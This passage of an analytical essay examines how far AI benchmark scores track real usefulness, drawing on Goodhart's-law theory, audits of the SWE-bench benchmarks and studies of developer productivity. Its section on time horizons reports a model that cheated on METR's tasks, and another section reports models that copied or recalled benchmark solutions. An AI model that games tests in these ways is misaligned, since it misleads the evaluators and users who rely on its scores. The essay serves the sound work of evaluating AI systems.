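El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect mathematically. They treat the score as the goal plus an error, keep only the candidates with the highest scores, and examine what happens to the goal as that group shrinks. The result depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, which describe how quickly extreme values become rare. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a normal distribution and much more slowly in a power law, which is often used to model city sizes and large fortunes.

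| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection by score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, but among the top candidates the score becomes a weaker guide |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal improves and then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal improves and then falls back towards the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
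| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Among the top candidates, higher scores go with lower values of the goal |

A very high score can come from high utility, a large error or some of each. If utility and error both have thin tails, a mix is the most likely explanation. For example, if both are normally distributed with equal variances, half of the leader's advantage comes from utility on average. If the error has a much thicker tail than utility, a very large error is the more likely explanation.

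El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the result weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add the label "benign" for cases like the normal one, in which the score's correlation with the goal fades among the top candidates but the goal keeps improving. In one of their examples, large errors tend to occur in candidates that do badly on the goal, so optimising the score drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a somewhat lighter tail. The way errors depend on the goal can therefore matter as much as the thickness of the tail.

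A high overall correlation offers limited protection against thick-tailed errors. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that narrowing the choice beyond the top 49% can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The score used to choose among 100,000 settings underestimated this drift. The score still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting with the highest score achieved 986 on the goal, while the best setting achieved 56,539. They caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

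Nobody knows which row of the table describes a real benchmark. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that this can't be known in advance, because developers can't specify their true goal precisely enough to determine how the error is distributed. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want a limit on optimisation. But not knowing the shape of the error's tail isn't evidence that the tail is thick. Most benchmark scores are also capped at 100%, so theorems about unbounded scores don't apply directly. The pool with leaked answers shows that bounded errors can still do the same kind of damage if a few are large compared with the real differences between models. Whether a particular test has such errors has to be checked empirically.

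### Causal: raising the score without raising what it stood for

A score and a goal can be correlated without either causing the other. Raising the score may then bring the goal no closer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a system trained to rate answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by this rating makes them longer without improving them.

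Aiming at a score can hurt progress toward the real goal, because the work that raises the score takes time away from everything else. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in employment in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for measured results draws effort away from the rest, as in Campbell's example of teaching that aims at test scores. If the neglected parts matter enough, the employer can do better by paying a fixed wage.

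Suppose a developer similarly has to divide 10 months of engineering time between a measured quality, such as success on coding tests, and an unmeasured one, such as asking the user to clarify unclear instructions. Each quality is worth 10 times the square root of the months spent on it, so both have diminishing returns. The benchmark score is the value of the measured quality alone, and utility is the sum of both values.

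| Months on the measured quality | Months on the unmeasured quality | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 28.3 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

If the developer moves all its engineering time to the measured quality, the score rises by 41% and utility falls by 29%. In the last row, the developer has doubled its engineering time and the score is twice that in the first row, but users are no better off.

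This result depends on the two qualities competing for effort. If work on one also improves the other, aiming at the score can benefit users even in ways the test doesn't measure. For example, better reasoning helps with both coding and spotting ambiguous instructions. Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" accounts of why benchmark scores rise together differ on roughly this point. If the deep account is right, training for the test would also improve much of what the test leaves out.

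Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with the same total amount of training but different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks they examined were limited.

LMArena objects that the experiment doesn't show that human voters would react the same way, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena, but that correlation might weaken once a developer trains specifically for one of the two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that targeted training can raise one score with little benefit elsewhere, but weaker evidence about Arena's own ranking.

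### Adversarial: gaming the test

In the adversarial case, someone deliberately exploits the difference between the measure and the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) discusses people who try to game a metric, but an AI model can also do it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) noted that the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do this, but that later models might be.

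It is often hard to tell from a score whether anyone has gamed it. A model may have seen the answers by accident, and while such contamination raises scores, faulty tests can lower them. Two OpenAI audits of widely used coding benchmarks found both contamination and faulty tests.

#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug description and the project's code from before the repair. It has to write a change that passes tests it can't see, some for the repair itself and some to check that everything else still works. The tests don't check whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

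OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description left open. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair with another name would fail.
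- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages are of the 138 difficult problems, not the full 500. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

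Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth about 6 points of the total score. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled from the project's release notes a required parameter that the description didn't ask for.

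The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that no one could deduce, even a model that can fix the bug will fail unless it has memorized the original repair, so the problem measures memory more than programming skill.

OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. The audit supports distrust of small differences near the top. It showed that a model can recall some repairs under determined questioning, but it didn't measure how often recall decided the result, so it doesn't show how many points any model gained from memory. It also doesn't show that a developer cheated, since the projects are public and models learn from public code.

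#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. Its first audit had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. Over eight months, leading models' success rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. After a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation.

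An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then examined in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, which led to 249 (34.1%) being classified as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

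Some of these faults lower scores, as in the older benchmark, because tests reject correct work or descriptions omit a requirement. Others inflate scores because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The human reviewers chose inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The top score is also higher than these findings suggest it should be. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed a fair number of broken tasks. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory might explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark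 after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

Because some errors raise the score and others lower it, a reader can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A model with a lower score may even be better at programming, if the tests rejected its correct code while the higher-scoring model copied or remembered the answers.

#### Three time horizons for one model

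Evaluators must decide how to score a success that breaks the rules, such as a copied solution. METR (2026) faced this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here broadly means passing a task by breaking its rules or exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work.

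The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon varied enormously with the treatment of these attempts. The magazine R&D World reports all three values:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same in every row. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating also removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which was already scarce. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

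METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Of the three treatments, this one probably best reflects usefulness to most users. A system that only makes the bookkeeper's invoices look matched has cost her money, and a disguised failure may well be worse for her than an obvious one, since she is less likely to catch it. But 11.3 hours could understate the model's capability, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account before publication.

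### Do rankings survive?

These cases show that benchmark scores can be badly misleading, but not that they usually are, because auditors tend to look where they already suspect trouble. A fairer check is to test the same models on newly written questions of the same kind.

The best-known check concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had tuned models to the same test images for years, so there was good reason to expect inflated scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point a model had gained on the old images corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new ones.

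Absolute scores fell on the new images, but the progress from older to newer models carried over, which is the opposite of what tuning to the test should produce. If recent models had merely learned the peculiarities of the old images, their latest gains would have shrunk or disappeared on the new set. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall in scores mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

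Some language models score lower when familiar benchmark problems are replaced with new ones, but others do not. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new grade-school mathematics problems written to match GSM8K. In the final version of the paper, some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little or no decline. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to decline more, which suggests that memorization had raised their GSM8K scores.

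Scores on the newer SWE-bench Pro started far below those on SWE-bench Verified. But its tasks are longer and many are faulty, so we can't tell from the difference how much of the Verified scores was due to contamination. To measure that, a new benchmark would have to match the difficulty of the original.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and quotes his description of them as "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt, who studied the trade-offs of multi-task benchmarks with Guanhua Zhang, centres his defence of benchmarks on rankings. He argues that researchers need to know which of two methods is better more than they need an exact accuracy figure. If the methods keep the same order on new data, a benchmark can guide progress even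 though its absolute scores don't hold up.

If contamination adds 10 points to each of two models' scores, the scores are wrong but the ranking is right. Suppose instead that model A is truly 3 points better than model B, and contamination adds 4 points to A's score and 10 to B's. B then leads by 3. The ranking stays correct when the distortion differs between models by less than the real gap between them. ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same images, which helped keep the distortion similar. Language model developers choose their own training data and usually don't disclose it.

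Hardt has acknowledged this weakness. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) showed that comparisons between language models partly reflect how much each model was trained on the kind of task being tested, even if it never saw the actual questions. The paper proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks then ranked the models much more similarly. That supports Hardt's view that a stable order exists beneath the distortions. But the method requires permission to train the model, which outsiders often don't have, and customers use the model as the developer supplies it, without this extra training.

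Even if models rank exactly the same on fresh questions, much about their usefulness remains unknown. New problems written to match GSM8K can't show whether a model is better at handling invoices, or whether its developer neglected something that neither GSM8K nor the new problems measure.

The bookkeeper also needs to know a system's actual success rate, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose two systems score 88% and 86% on a test of invoice matching, but contamination has added 10 points to each, so their true success rates are 78% and 76%. The ranking is still correct, but both systems are below her break-even rate of 80%. Going by the published score, she would expect to earn $3.20 per batch by delegating to the better system without checking its work, but she would actually lose 80 cents per batch. Unless she has a cheap way to check their work, she should use neither system.

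## Do users get better results from higher-scoring systems?

A test on fresh questions can show whether a score holds up, but not whether people who use the system get more done. To find that out, researchers have to study the users. They can ask whether users gain as much as the score suggests, and whether higher-scoring models help them more than lower-scoring ones. Gains can be smaller than the scores suggest even if the higher-scoring model is still the better choice.

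The ideal study of whether higher-scoring models give users better results would randomly assign users to models with different scores and compare their work. Few studies do this. Most compare people who have AI with people who don't, which tests whether AI helps at all. The models are also often out of date by the time the results appear. This matters most when a study finds no benefit, because that result for a model from early 2025 is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

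### Experienced programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were open-source programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

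Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks partly show where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they had to write prompts, wait for the output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its work. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. Becker and colleagues think AI could still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

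Time is only one part of utility, and some participants found the work less effortful with AI. The models are also several generations old, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to current tools. The programmers' mistaken impression is a more lasting concern, because many claims about the benefits of AI rely on user reports. METR (2026) has since surveyed people about the speed and value they gained from AI tools around March 2026, but it warns that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

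METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning programmers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new ones, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. (A review of research on AI coding, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, but it went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup.)

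METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

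A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to 1 hour each and the other eight to 9.5 hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the programmer submits only the other eight tasks, the measured saving is 5%, from 80 hours to 76.

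For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post that reanalyses the data, gets a 20% speedup by deliberately choosing values that favour AI. The figure is meant to explore these selection effects, not to serve as a best guess. METR believes programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

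### Would a project accept the code?

Part of the gap between coding scores and benefits could come from how benchmarks grade the code. Passing the tests in SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that the maintainers who review changes to a project would accept the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, from 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, to review 296 solutions by five AI models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

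The reviewers also assessed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR took this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, and divided the models' approval rates by it. An approval rate of 34% would therefore become 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores (35 points without it), and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR also checked 27 problems for the opposite error, in which the tests reject code that a maintainer would accept, and found it in only one. However, OpenAI found many such tests among the benchmark's hardest problems.

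Approval rates rose with newer models. They seemed to rise more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error of that difference is 5.5 points. If the comparison includes only models that held the top score when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than benchmark scores. The study is therefore strong evidence about the size of the gap between approval rates and benchmark scores, but weak evidence about whether the gap is growing.

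An approval rate can also miss progress that users would notice. The rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on code quality. A programmer would usually rather tidy up working code than search for a bug.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and received no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, which made careful reviewing harder, but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. METR suggests that the gap makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial slightly less surprising. The best models at the time of that trial could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, but that score doesn't show how much of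 their code a maintainer would have wanted.

### From more code to more software

Other researchers have followed much larger groups of programmers in their ordinary work. These studies cover newer tools, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so the results depend on how well the researchers separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are sets of changes to shared code that a programmer proposes and colleagues usually review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month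 in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. About 12 percentage points of this came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest accumulated with use. Two stricter methods give average effects of only about 14% and 18% over the months after adoption, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but they are more certain of the effect's direction than its size.

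The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could have been due to chance. This pattern fits METR's first trial, where people worked on large, mature projects they knew well.

The company had made pull requests a target, but the evidence suggests that developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, He and colleagues point out that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

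The extra code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work. The company's pull request count reflected the faster coding but not the less thorough human review.

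Reversals of earlier changes didn't become more common, so quality does not seem to have dropped suddenly, though this measure would miss many slower problems. There is some reason to worry about those, because *Vibe Coding* cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers showing that review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than individual output. He and colleagues also describe their company as unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects, so other companies should probably expect less.

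A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains through to the public release of software. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included people who were using AI without leaving any public sign of it.

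The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that carry out tasks alone. The table shows their combined effect about five to seven months after adoption.

| Measure of output | Compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
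| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Lines of code also grew, though some of that growth may reflect wordier code rather than more work. The release figure comes from a smaller sample, since most developers publish no releases in a given period. It also excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases.

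People may also adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make any tool appear to increase their output. Demirer and colleagues tested this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, while those who adopted the second generation of AI tools made 109% more. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the increase seen with AI tools, but not most of it.

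Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, more code is a poor substitute for this work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when no replacement is possible, and the results fit a value of 0.25. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code and human effort, a simple version of the formula is

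output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but any weights lead to a ceiling of this kind. With several stages in a row, the gain shrinks at each one.

Demirer and colleagues measured the use of new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may provide much of the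 benefit.

### Novices in a laboratory

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a mistake in a laboratory may take days to show up, and good instructions don't help someone who can't carry them out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

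Hong and colleagues chose the models for their results on relevant biology benchmarks, and leading models outscore experts on some of these. In the laboratory, however, 4 participants with access to models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of those without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

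The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, though this rarely led to a finished result.

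Participants' conversations with the models partly explain the results. For cell culture, the models gave people usable step-by-step instructions. For molecular cloning, which involves choosing the right pieces of DNA, they often gave people the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to do something by hand. Those with models also thought the models were less useful at the end of the study than they had near the beginning, while those without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

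The benefit seems much larger on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with access often scored close to or above the models alone. They did not benefit on one test, which asked for long answers about virology. The difference between the two studies' results suggests that inexperienced people can get good answers from a model but need more than those answers in a laboratory. It doesn't measure the effect of physical work, because the studies used different participants and tasks.

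The models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove one obstacle, but the trial can't show how many more people would then finish.

### Do better models help more?

Most studies so far compare working with AI to working without it. An early exception was RealHumanEval, a 2024 study in which programmers solved coding problems using models with different benchmark scores. Programmers with higher-scoring models were generally more productive, but the gains weren't proportional to the differences in score. The economist Ali Merali ran a similar experiment with professional translators, who worked faster and produced better translations when they used models trained with more computing power. He compared models by computing power rather than benchmark score, but the two usually rise together. Both studies suggest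 that users get better results from higher-scoring models, but the models they tested are now obsolete.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from the timing of the gains. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release in 2025. The increase in their commits shrank and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 used the same underlying model throughout the study period, and their gains did not grow. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the later gains.

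He and colleagues could not confirm this at their company. Output rose around the time of three model releases, but developers were also using AI more heavily over the same months. As a check, the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The same problem could affect the Claude Code result, since early adopters may have changed their habits in late 2025 or benefited from improvements to the software around the model. That study's records also end in December 2025, only weeks after Opus 4.5 came out.

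Another reason for caution is that this evidence concerns commits rather than releases. If a 180% rise in commits leads to a 30% rise in releases, a better model could help people write much more code but publish only a little more software.

### Index points and revenue

What customers pay is a broader kind of evidence. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated that AI revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. If that relation were smooth, each point would add about 17% to revenue. This links the index empirically to something outside the tests. It also suggests that equal gains on the index could correspond to larger and larger gains in economic importance.

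People don't usually keep paying for something that is no use to them, so rising revenue is some evidence of rising benefit. But revenue doesn't measure how much users benefit. If a $20 monthly subscription saves the bookkeeper $200 worth of work a month, she gains $180. Doubling the price would double the developer's revenue from her but reduce her gain to $160. If competition instead brought the price down to $10, that revenue would halve and her gain would rise to $190. People who use a free service add nothing to subscription revenue, however much they benefit.

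Revenue also grows when more people become customers, even if each gains no more than earlier customers did. Existing customers may also spend more without benefiting proportionally more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Using spending to measure the benefit would have overestimated the growth in output by a factor of about 12. Part of the spending may have been an investment in learning to use the tools, or a response to management's target.

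Customers can also be wrong about what they are getting. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people with that impression might well have paid for it.

Finally, the index and revenue have both risen year after year, but so have the number of AI products, the marketing behind them and people's familiarity with them. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will fit a neat curve. The estimate would be better evidence about models if, among those available at the same time and at a similar price, those with higher index scores also earned more per user.

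### Slope and level together

The most plausible reading of this evidence is that users do get better results from higher-scoring systems. The maintainers approved more code from newer models, stronger models produced better results in the experiments that assigned models at random, and the timing of gains among Claude Code users also supports this reading. Each result has a different weakness, so these weaknesses are unlikely to have produced the same pattern by accident. It remains unclear how much results improve as scores rise. None of these studies randomly assigned users to models released in 2026, and none gives a figure, such as minutes saved per benchmark point, that a buyer could apply to a new model.

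Users' results usually improve less than the systems' scores would lead one to expect, but the reasons and remedies differ from study to study.

| Where the benefit is lost | Example | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Code that passes the tests but breaks something else; wrong DNA sequences | A better model, or another attempt with feedback |
| The interaction | A programmer uses AI on a task that is quicker by hand | Experience, training or better-designed tools |
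| Checking | Each reviewer's load doubles | More reviewers, or output that needs less checking |
| Later stages | More commits but few more releases; new apps without more use | Changes to the rest of the work |

A bad result can look the same whether the model was wrong or the user asked the wrong question. Researchers can tell these causes apart by testing the model both alone and with users. METR's maintainers judged code that models had written without a user, so interaction can't explain why they rejected it. The two causes are harder to separate in the laboratory, because a more experienced biologist might have asked better questions and received the right sequences.

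A better model directly addresses only the first problem. It can ease the next two if it needs fewer instructions and makes fewer mistakes, although a reviewer who can't tell which code is sound still has to read all of it. It may not help with the last. Suppose a new model lets the bookkeeper match twice as many batches of invoices a day, without errors, but her manager has to approve each payment and can't work any faster. The firm pays its suppliers no sooner, even though the model's higher score is accurate and the bookkeeper uses the model well.

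## Do benchmarks built from paid work measure usefulness better?

Trials with users take months, so a buyer can rarely wait for one before choosing a model. A quicker approach is to test models on work that somebody would pay for instead of exam questions. Three well-known benchmarks do this: GDPval, from OpenAI; the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI; and APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce data for AI developers.

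Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed all three for Epoch AI in February 2026.

| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Freelancers supplied past projects | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
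| Grader | Human experts | Human experts | A language model with a checklist |
| Success | Work is as good as a professional's, or better | Work is as good as the freelancer's, or better | Work meets every item on the checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

*GDPval* (2025) draws its tasks from the highest-earning knowledge occupations in sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Together, these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a client's request and a price list. Experts compare the model's file with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

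Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses projects supplied by 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, along with the original briefs and the work they delivered. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of it. The median project took 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raise the average. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

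APEX-Agents sets its tasks in 33 simulated workplaces. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, these average more than 160 files each and include email, chat and a calendar. An agent might have to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, while working in a file system that also holds documents about an unrelated client.

### Why the scores were so far apart

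The gap between the best scores has little to do with their coming from different models. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks at a very high reasoning setting, but succeeded on 2.5% of RLI projects at a medium setting. Human judges answer nearly the same question in both benchmarks.

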